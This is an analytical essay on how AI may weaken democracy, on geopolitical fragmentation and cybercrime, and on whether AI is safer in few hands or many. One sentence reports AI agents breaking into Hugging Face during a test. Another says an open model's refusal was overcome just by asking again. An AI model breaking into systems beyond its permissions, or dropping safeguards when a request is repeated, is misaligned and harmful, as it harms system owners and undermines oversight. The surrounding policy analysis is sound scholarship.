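All three peaks came ten years or more before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. V-Dem's report on 2022 already put the level of democracy for the average citizen back where it was in 1986 and counted 42 countries where democracy was declining. V-Dem recalculates its scores every year, so the two reports are not strictly comparable, but most of the fall had probably happened before generative AI could have contributed much.

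The biggest recent change was in the United States, which in 2025 stopped counting as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Nord and colleagues blame a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. Their score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell by a third in one year, while their scores for elections held steady. Governments that erode democracy mostly use old methods. Of the 44 such governments, 32 censor the media and 30 repress civil society.

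These scores are experts' judgements. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often rulers lose elections, show little global decline, so some of the fall in the scores may reflect experts becoming more pessimistic.

AI did not start this decline, but it could deepen it in three ways. Rulers may stop needing their citizens, software may replace the officials and soldiers who could refuse an order, and courts, universities and the press may lose the expertise that makes them work. There is some evidence that democracies are already losing this expertise. The best evidence that AI helps rulers suppress opposition comes from China. The idea that rulers will stop needing citizens is a forecast about much more capable AI.

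### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from a bleak view of why governments build schools. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments and companies look after people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because people can threaten their power through votes or revolt.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies stop hiring juniors, then replace staff further up, until only the top executives remain.
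3. Governments live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI, so spending on ordinary people no longer pays.
4. People who earn nothing have little to bargain with, and rulers with AI surveillance and drones need not fear a revolt.

For example, suppose a government spends $120,000 on a child's education, which raises that person's pay by $20,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $240,000, twice what it spent. If AI cut the gain in pay to $5,000 a year, the government would get back $60,000, half what it spent. Voters might demand the spending anyway, so the argument holds only if people lose political power along with their pay.

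Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without anyone wanting that outcome. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them. People do this deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and unintentionally, because these systems need people to do the work. Even a totalitarian state needs human secret police.

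If AI did the work, people would lose the influence they have, without intending it, because their work is needed. Deliberate influence would weaken too, since a strike achieves little if the employer does not need the strikers. Where the economy or the media already reward harmful behaviour, AI would pursue those rewards more efficiently. The damage would also spread, because companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion. Eventually people could lose control of resources and influence over events, and might struggle even to feed themselves.

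Drago and Laine mostly fear a small elite that controls AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians may be nearly as powerless as voters. Elections would continue, but ministers would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) presents an economist's version of the danger as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very severe outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

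### The evidence from oil

Both arguments rely on a comparison with rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals and need taxpayers less. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic, though the link varies widely between regions.

It is harder to establish whether oil is the cause, since oil countries differ from others in many ways. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data. They agreed that there may have been no curse before the 1970s, but found a pronounced one since about 1980. During the 1970s, governments had nationalised their oil industries and begun to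 collect money that used to go to foreign companies. Lall (2017) reached the same conclusion after correcting for missing data.

Oil seems to have harmed democracy once the money went to the state, and that timing matters for AI. If private companies keep most of the profits from AI, a government will depend on a few very large taxpayers, and the main danger is that those companies capture it. A government that owned half of every AI company, as Bernie Sanders has proposed, would be more like an oil state.

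Strong institutions seem to protect democracy in countries that find oil. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti compared each of 12 countries that had an oil shock with a weighted mix of similar countries that did not. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that had been highly democratic beforehand did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that many countries can copy Norway. V-Dem counted 45 liberal democracies in 2009 and 31 in 2025.

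Oman and Equatorial Guinea are both autocracies with oil. They had similar resource income per person, and each had a single long-serving ruler from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that the threat of revolt pushed Oman's rulers into building a welfare state. They expect AI to remove that threat, which would leave autocrats free to behave like Equatorial Guinea's.

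Retired people are a problem for the theory. They cost most rich democracies far more than they pay in tax, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions, because retired people vote. Mass unemployment alone would therefore not produce the curse in a democracy, unless elections also lost their power over politicians.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. In the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, each change makes the next one worse, and nobody organises effectively against these changes. Jedlička expects movements and counter-movements to redirect the technology, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they expect. The unpopularity of AI in the American elections of November 2026 supports this. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection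 and answered that economic pressure would weaken political resistance, but this is least convincing for the early years, when most people would still have jobs, savings and votes.

### What the labour share can show

If AI is making workers unnecessary, their share of national income should fall. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of American gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share was below half.

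Labour's 49.6% share of the American economy fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the share was falling before modern chatbots existed. It dropped from about 58% in 1970 to roughly 53% by the mid-2010s. Kulveit and colleagues write that the share has stayed at around 60% for over a century, but their measure also counts part of what self-employed people earn, so comparing their 60% with the 49.6% would wrongly suggest a collapse.

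Employees' share of total income can also fall without anyone losing a job. If employees receive $15.3 trillion of an economy's $30 trillion income, their share is 51%. If chipmakers and cloud companies then earn an extra $500 billion in profit while everyone else's income stays the same, that share drops to 50.2%. Nvidia's recent growth has had this kind of effect, because the company has made enormous profits and employs few people for its size.

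Drago and Laine propose a better test, which looks at where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The US government got about 9% of its revenue from corporate tax in fiscal year 2025 and about 84% from taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls, so it still depends heavily on its citizens. Norway shows that a country can exceed this test's warning level and remain a democracy.

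### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Forethought's coup scenarios depend on using AI to replace soldiers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues add that police and soldiers come from the population, so a government that harms their families risks losing their loyalty. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces were ready to break up a march of about 70,000 people but let it pass, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

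The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) give the example of Stanislav Petrov in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report a warning of an American missile launch that turned out to be a system error. They argue that an AI system has nothing at stake and no impulse to challenge its superiors.

People have carried out many terrible orders, and AI models refuse some requests, as Claude and ChatGPT did with some propagandists, so the difference in obedience is not absolute. But in experiments by Köbis and colleagues, models complied with requests to cheat far more often than human assistants did. Soldiers given the same order will also differ in what their consciences allow, whereas copies of one model will mostly give the same answer, and whoever trains the model can change that answer.

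AI already seems to help the Chinese state deal with unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after protests, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The software identified people, but human officers still had to arrest them. China was already an autocracy, so the study shows AI helping to keep an autocracy in place but provides little evidence about how a democracy becomes one.

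The nearest American case is Musk's DOGE, which Hartzog and Silbey describe as using AI to monitor federal employees and combining data that agencies had kept apart to protect privacy. But DOGE removed civil servants mainly by dismissing them or pressing them to leave, which depended more on the president's backing than on AI. Software could make such cuts last longer by doing enough of the missing work that voters don't notice the loss of staff.

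An AI supplier can sometimes refuse a government demand that officials can no longer refuse, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance, but the government can then turn to another supplier.

### Courts, universities and the press

Most of Hartzog and Silbey's argument does not depend on future AI. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and roles of a field such as law or journalism, which people maintain by working together. Training juniors, explaining decisions and arguing with colleagues take time, but they are also how people in a court or university notice its mistakes.

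Hartzog and Silbey think AI damages institutions in three ways. Staff stop practising and lose their skills when its answers are right, and have to spend time correcting the wrong ones. Rules built into software are harder to see and contest than rules an official has to explain. And people who consult AI instead of one another lose the trust that holds an organisation together.

Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 in unpaid taxes and cannot explain how its AI calculated the sum. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the authorities used an algorithm to look for benefit fraud and falsely accused about 30,000 parents. The algorithm was an older kind of system, so this harm did not require generative AI. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, which shows that parliament and the press could still hold it to account, though far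 too late for many families.

The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% after. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop. There is no comparable measurement for judges or reporters.

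The evidence from the law is more mixed. Lawyers have filed hundreds of documents citing cases that AI invented, but the public knows about them because judges and opposing lawyers checked. The courts' slow procedures worked, though the checking took up judges' time. On trust, Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI-made work that creates more work for whoever receives it. In the survey, 42% of recipients came to see the colleague who sent it as less trustworthy.

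In a reply quoted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to be, and pay too little attention to cases where AI might repair existing faults. For example, a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer is choosing between a chatbot and no advice at all. A review of both papers in Jotwell, an online law journal, adds that public trust in institutions has been falling for years.

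The evidence suggests that institutions lose skill and trust when they let AI replace training and explanation. Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", which is much too strong for this evidence. Institutions can limit the damage without banning AI, for instance by requiring judges to write their own reasons and by examining students in person.

### AI that helps citizens

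The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make the opposing case in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). They argue that AI magnifies its users' power, so its effect on democracy depends on who uses it. They want people to resist harmful uses, but also to adopt AI where it makes government more responsive.

Takahiro Anno, an engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered thousands of voters' questions. He lost, but won a seat in Japan's upper house the next year. The Californian news organisation CalMatters uses AI to search politicians' speeches, votes and donations for possible stories. In Brazil, judges use AI to get through a huge backlog of cases, although lawyers also use it to file new ones.

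*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the largest experiment on AI and public deliberation. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind put more than 5,000 people in Britain into small groups to discuss divisive questions. Each member wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose the one with the broadest predicted support. Members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

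Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. This preference was modest, and it does not show that the statements would make wise policy. The method's main advantage is that a model can mediate for thousands of groups at once, while good human mediators are scarce.

In an earlier experiment, Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control and had them talk online. In some pairs, one person had an AI assistant that suggested more polite or understanding ways to phrase a message. The other person rated the conversation more highly and was more willing to respect opponents' right to their views. The assistant did not change participants' positions on guns, which is a good result because it was meant only to improve the conversation.

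Taiwan has used such methods to make policy. In 2024 its digital ministry invited people by text message to discuss online scams, many of which used deepfakes of celebrities. It chose a representative group of 447 people, who met in small online rooms where AI helped to run and summarise the discussions. Parliament passed a law that year requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements.

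The model's supplier could slant the summaries in such a process, although outsiders can check them if the organisers publish what participants wrote. Getting a government to act on the result is harder. V-Dem found that public deliberation had worsened in 26 countries over the past decade, and these tools might help there. Freedom of expression worsened in 44 countries, and the tools will not stop a government from censoring newspapers.

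## Does a divided world make these dangers harder to contain?

Courts, regulators and police mostly have authority in only one country, while companies, criminals and propagandists operate in many, so controlling them usually requires governments to cooperate. In the fragmented world order of "Turmoil", governments have largely stopped cooperating. Rivalry between states could shelter wrongdoers by leading governments to protect or employ criminals, loosen their rules to attract companies, or stop sharing evidence with one another.

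### Criminals who work for a state

In October 2026 hackers stole $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft of its kind on record. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a small unit of North Korean state hackers. The sum equals 22% of North Korea's annual output, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026). Suspected North Korean attacks account for nearly 89% of reported losses from cryptocurrency theft so far in 2026, up from 15% in 2021.

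A single theft, from Binance, accounts for much of that rise. North Korea has stolen $7.4 billion this year, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. Without the Binance theft, its total would be about $1 billion and its share of all losses roughly half.

AI's part in the theft is uncertain. An investigator at TRM Labs inferred from the group's new techniques that it was using AI heavily, but also called deceiving people its "bread and butter", according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. The break-in began with an engineer's compromised laptop. The better-documented uses of AI are modest. *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, through which the United States and ten allies track North Korea, describes hackers who used ChatGPT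 to debug code and invent identities for remote job applications. TraderTraitor also obtained accounts with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI tool, and an American company cannot close those accounts.

The thieves still have to turn the cryptocurrency into money they can spend. They swap it for other currencies, pass it through "mixers" that pool many people's funds, and move it between blockchains. Software can do most of this, but the last step needs a broker who pays out cash, and usually a bank. MSMT found that North Koreans relied heavily on brokers in China and used at least 15 Chinese banks. Some MSMT members had given China most of this information, including names, in 2024.

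This doesn't show that the Chinese government approved, and the hackers attacked Chinese companies too. But the need to launder money holds criminals back much less where the police leave their launderers alone. Without launderers' help, stolen money can be useless. In 2024 North Korean programmers took $62.5 million from an online game, struggled to move it and gave it back.

Russia's help is more deliberate. In 2017 Russia and China voted for a UN ban on North Koreans earning income abroad. Yet Russia now disguises North Korean labourers as students, some of whom build military drones in Russian factories, according to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). Labourers in at least 17 countries earned the regime $450 million to $800 million in 2025. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) criticises MSMT for treating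 IT workers, who mostly earn wages, as an extension of the hacking units. Expelling the workers would stop the wages, but preventing the thefts requires better security at the exchanges.

A government can also shelter criminals just by not arresting them. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine weeks later, and cooperation on cybercrime soon collapsed. Since February 2025 a North Korean group has rented ransomware from Qilin, a Russia-based gang that MSMT considers criminal rather than state-run, and has used it on an American healthcare provider. The REvil arrests are good evidence that rivalry itself matters, because they show Russia could act against such gangs when it chose to.

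North Korean hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, when Russia and China still supported new sanctions on North Korea, so rivalry between the major powers did not create this kind of crime.

### Countries that bid for companies

Governments have long competed for companies by offering low taxes. In 2016 the European Commission found that Apple had paid a tax rate of 0.005% on one Irish subsidiary's 2014 profits, and ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion. Ireland and Apple both challenged the order in court, and lost in 2024.

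Countries could also compete for companies by loosening safety rules. In a hypothetical example, a company pays $10 billion a year in tax, split equally between two countries with the same rules. If one country loosens its rules, the company moves all its business there. The looser rules cause $8 billion of harm a year, which the two countries share equally because the company's products cross borders. The country that loosened its rules is $1 billion a year better off, and the other is $9 billion a year worse off.

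| | Country B stays strict | Country B loosens its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Country A stays strict | A gains $5 billion, B gains $5 billion | A loses $4 billion, B gains $6 billion |
| Country A loosens its rules | A gains $6 billion, B loses $4 billion | A gains $1 billion, B gains $1 billion |

Country A gains more by loosening its rules whatever country B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore loosen their rules and end up with $1 billion each, instead of the $5 billion each would get if both stayed strict. If all the harm fell on the country with loose rules, loosening them while its neighbour stayed strict would earn it only $2 billion, so it would have no reason to do so.

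An agreement would solve the problem, but rivalry makes agreements hard to keep. More than 130 countries backed a minimum corporate tax of 15% in 2021, but in January 2026, after American threats of retaliation, they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions.

The evidence is thinner for AI. The Contrarian's *What Happens When Every Nation Has Its Own AI?* predicts an "outsized advantage" for the country with the cheapest power and the loosest zoning and data rules, but gives no example of a country that dropped a safety rule to attract an AI company. However, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the strictest parts of the EU's AI law, partly to help European firms compete. Large markets also have some defence, since the EU can apply its law to any company that sells there, wherever it is based.

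### Evidence that no longer crosses borders

A UN panel of experts used to investigate breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. Russia, which was reportedly receiving North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed the next month. The *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, which the British foreign ministry issued with ten other governments, describes the team as an attempt to fill the gap.

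The new team still gathers detailed evidence, but it has less authority than the old panel, which included Russian and Chinese experts. Moscow and Beijing can dismiss a team made up of Washington and its allies. Vietnam, Laos, Pakistan and Argentina have all acted on its findings, according to *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026). (The title is mistaken, since the UN did not write the report.) But nearly all the North Korean IT workers are in China and Russia.

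Sharing information also fails if the recipient doesn't trust the sender. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The main new attempt at cooperation is a treaty that would commit countries to help one another investigate cybercrime and collect electronic evidence. Russia first proposed it, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. According to the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research group based in Geneva, North Korea was among the first countries to sign it, in Hanoi in October 2025. Signing the treaty is therefore evidently weak evidence of how a government behaves.

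*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the convention by 4 December 2026, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and the United States has not signed. Even Vietnam, which hosted the signing, declared that it would use the treaty as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same.

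Human rights groups object that the treaty could help governments pursue their critics. Countries can use it to share electronic evidence on any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish dissent that severely. The treaty contains human rights safeguards, but much of how they apply depends on national law. A country that refuses to cooperate can therefore protect people, such as an exile whose emails another government wants to read.

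Some governments want to expand the treaty, and will discuss a supplementary protocol in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the deliberate use of AI to spread false information. Russia's draft also covers extremism and "historical content". The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before adding any offence. The Chinese offence might catch some propagandists, but a corrupt minister could use it to prosecute a journalist who publishes a genuine recording.

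Many countries already cooperate under the older Budapest Convention, which had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia and China never joined it, so the new treaty would mainly add cooperation between governments that distrust one another.

### The UN's work on crime and AI

The UN's older arrangements for fighting organised crime are in poor shape. *Wind of Change* (Tennant, 2026), a GI-TOC brief, reports that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime faces $130 million of budget cuts for 2026 and 2027, and had no permanent head for six months. Countries review one another's compliance with the Palermo Convention, the UN's main treaty on organised crime, but have finished only two reviews. The next stage cannot begin until three-quarters of the treaty's members, more than 140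 countries, have completed their first review.

GI-TOC campaigns for a larger role for civil society, so it has an interest in showing that governments are failing, but these figures are easy to check. Rivalry doesn't explain all of them. American funding cuts caused part of the budget crisis, and slow procedures and a lack of money held back the reviews. Tennant also reports that the most harmful criminals in GI-TOC's global index are officials who protect or run illegal trade. Those officials would still have power if governments got along.

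The UN has new institutions for AI but no rules. Governments held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Its chairs reported that countries still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second meeting, in May 2027, is supposed to find common ground on priorities. A separate scientific panel can advise governments but not bind them. In September it published a brief on AI agents that had broken into the online platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway called for an independent supervisory body (dpa-AFX, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*).

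The US government opposes such a body. That month White House official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme of control", according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). At the same meeting Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked for international safety standards, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports. A government refusing shared rules that its own companies requested is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies are escaping governments. The companies risked little by asking, though, since the United States can veto anything the council proposes.

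### How division limits companies and states

Rivalry also makes it harder for one company or country to dominate. In June 2026, Washington temporarily restricted Anthropic's strongest models for all foreigners, including the company's own foreign staff. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that the episode gave governments everywhere a reason to build their own AI. Many could start from Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. In "Silicon blackmail", the American companies' threat to leave Europe fails once Europe has its own model.

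France, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have national AI programmes or plans for them. They need the same suppliers, which limits their independence. The Contrarian points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about nine in ten of the world's advanced chips. Prospect cites a Canadian study that found that three American companies control 85% of the country's cloud computing. A national model that runs on an American cloud protects a government from an AI company, but not from the cloud provider or the US government.

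National programmes may also weaken governments' control over companies at home. A government that has funded a national champion has much the same conflict of interest as one that owns shares in it, and can excuse leniency by pointing to foreign rivals. Division therefore protects governments less from capture by their own companies than from coercion by foreign ones.

| Danger | Effect of division | Main reason |
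|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime and fraud | Worse | Criminals and launderers find safe countries |
| Terrorism | Somewhat worse | Governments distrust one another's warnings |
| Propaganda from abroad | Mixed | Rivals sponsor it, but also expose it |
| A company coercing a foreign state | Less likely | The state can turn to another supplier |
| A company capturing its own government | Possibly worse | Governments protect national champions |
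| One country dominating through AI | Less likely | Other powers build their own AI |

Division makes crime harder to contain because criminals need only one safe country, but it makes domination harder to achieve because a would-be dominant power has to overcome every rival. Suppose ten countries could shelter a gang, and each has a 90% chance of cooperating with foreign police. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is 35%. If a leading company has three foreign rivals, and each independently has an even chance of keeping up, the chance that at least one does is 88%.

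A Chinese open-weight model that frees a small country from American suppliers is also available to a gang that wants to avoid being cut off by them.

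## Is AI safer in few hands or in many?

Keeping advanced AI away from criminals usually means leaving it with a few companies, and loosening those companies' hold on it usually gives criminals access too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes this conflict, distinguishing "bottom-up" misuse by individuals and small groups from "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations. A government afraid of bioterrorism might restrict AI to a trusted minority and watch everyone else closely, which could create a regime that nobody could remove.

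One argument for restricting access to strong AI models is that the least cautious developer decides for everybody whether a model is released. If 19 research teams keep a dangerous biological model private and the twentieth publishes it, terrorists can download it. But restriction also carries a risk, because whoever controls the only strong models could use them to shape what people believe and suppress opposition.

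Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to balance the two dangers. But most of the measures they list beside this warning limit what the public can do. Developers would check who their customers are, offer dangerous abilities only on their own servers, and show that a model poses little risk before publishing it. The main measure aimed at companies is legal liability for the harm their systems cause. Liability would also favour large companies, because a small developer could not afford the damages from a disaster.

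### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model this kind of balance in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. They plot the power of the state against the power of society, meaning citizens' ability to organise and push back. A state much stronger than society becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses its citizens, while one too weak to keep order or provide services is an "absent Leviathan". Liberty survives only in a strip between the two, where state and society are each strong enough to check the other. A country stays in that strip only if both keep growing stronger, since each is always trying to gain on the other.

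*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI to score the strength of state and society throughout countries' histories. Britain and the United States end up inside the corridor, while China leaves it for state dominance after 1949, as Iran does after 1979. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores about 3.2 for both state and society, compared with 5.7 and 6.4 for Colombia, a moderate case. The Congo's scores are balanced, but balance isn't enough because state and society both have to be strong.

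*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AGI could push a free country out of the corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. People put up with many laws partly because nobody enforces them fully, and AGI could make enforcement almost complete. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this and the police mostly let them, but regulators could see exactly what the software did.

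If AGI spreads faster among private groups than among governments, Bullock and colleagues expect people to use it to hide money, invent identities or organise insurgencies faster than officials can follow.

However, the model has no obvious place for a mega-corporation. A company that captured a government would leave the country with a strong state and a weak society, which looks like despotism even though the government is not really in charge. "Society" is also too broad a category, because an open-weight AI model helps both a tenants' association and a ransomware gang, but only the association strengthens citizens against the state. Bullock and colleagues say little about concentrated corporate power beyond a call to modernise antitrust law.

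### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in few hands or many. According to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*, the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old. On the same tasks, an earlier Anthropic model had almost never turned a flaw into a working attack. Mythos's ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking, so other developers were likely to reach it too.

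Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

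The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then, checking flaws, reporting them and getting patches installed took longer than finding them.

Anybody who uses the repaired software benefits, but Anthropic, a private company, decided whose software to protect first. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reports that the original partners were mostly American and that Anthropic declined to name the new ones. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whom it had left out.

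Anthropic did not have this ability to itself for long. On 30 April, about three weeks after Glasswing began, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, and that GPT-5.5 was already on general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos around seven months ahead of the trend on a combined score from hacking tests, so OpenAI had made a similar leap at almost the same time. Anthropic could delay its own model but not OpenAI's, a problem Hendrycks and colleagues had warned about.

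Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, though the gap is shrinking. AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four and five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The institute cautioned that this does not predict how soon open models will repeat the leap that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. Open models also have weaker safeguards. When V4-Pro refused a task, asking again was enough to make it comply, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

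The week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of the leading AI companies. In early May the administration agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to review their strongest models before sale. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, on 9 June. Three days later the government barred foreigners from both models.

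Anthropic could comply with the US government's directive only by cutting off every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that even the National Security Agency, which was using the latest Mythos, was affected. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on rules for future models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) adds that the government can reimpose the controls, and that OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request.

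Anthropic at first decided alone who could use such a model, but by July the government could overrule it. Neither followed a procedure that a legislature had designed for such decisions. Anthropic said in its June statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The arrangement has continued with a later model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company offers this model only to vetted security teams and life scientists, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards.

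### What a delay costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company builds a model that can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. It gives the model to defenders immediately, but only for repairs, and they fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. Criminals get the same ability when the company publishes the model's weights. If the company hasn't published them by month six, a rival will publish an equally good model then.

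| Delay before release | Flaws left when criminals get the ability | Company's exclusive lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | None |
| 2 months | 500 | 2 months |
| 4 months | 250 | 4 months |
| 6 months | 125 | 6 months |
| 12 months | 125 | 6 months |

If each piece of software has one flaw, the first two months of delay protect 500 pieces that criminals could otherwise have attacked. Months five and six protect only 125, but they lengthen the company's lead by as much as the first two. After month six, waiting achieves nothing because the rival has published.

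A lead of a few months matters little at today's pace. But if AI sped up a company's research tenfold while its rivals still worked at the old speed, each extra two months of delay would add 18 months of ordinary progress to the company's lead (20 for the company, minus two for its rivals). The best delay therefore gets shorter as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when the models are likely to be most dangerous.

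Faster repairs ease the conflict. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every month, 250 would be left after a two-month delay, instead of after four months as before. Paying maintainers and small hospitals to install patches protects people as a longer delay would, without giving the company more time alone.

The example does not apply well to biology. Nobody can protect people in advance against every possible pathogen, so the number of weaknesses would hardly fall while the company waited. If a model could help a novice start an epidemic, it is better not to publish the weights at all and to restrain the company in other ways.

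### Remedies between the extremes

The remedies in the table leave advanced AI with more than one company, or let someone monitor those who have it. The judgements assume that each remedy works roughly as intended.

| Remedy | Power of AI companies | Misuse by criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing access among vetted parties | Somewhat lower | Slightly higher |
| Outside audits of internal models | Lower | About the same |
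| Several suppliers for governments | Lower | Slightly higher |
| Delayed open release | Lower after the delay | Higher, and nobody can undo it |
| Antitrust law | Lower, but slowly | About the same, or higher |
| Public ownership stakes | Partly moves to the government | About the same |

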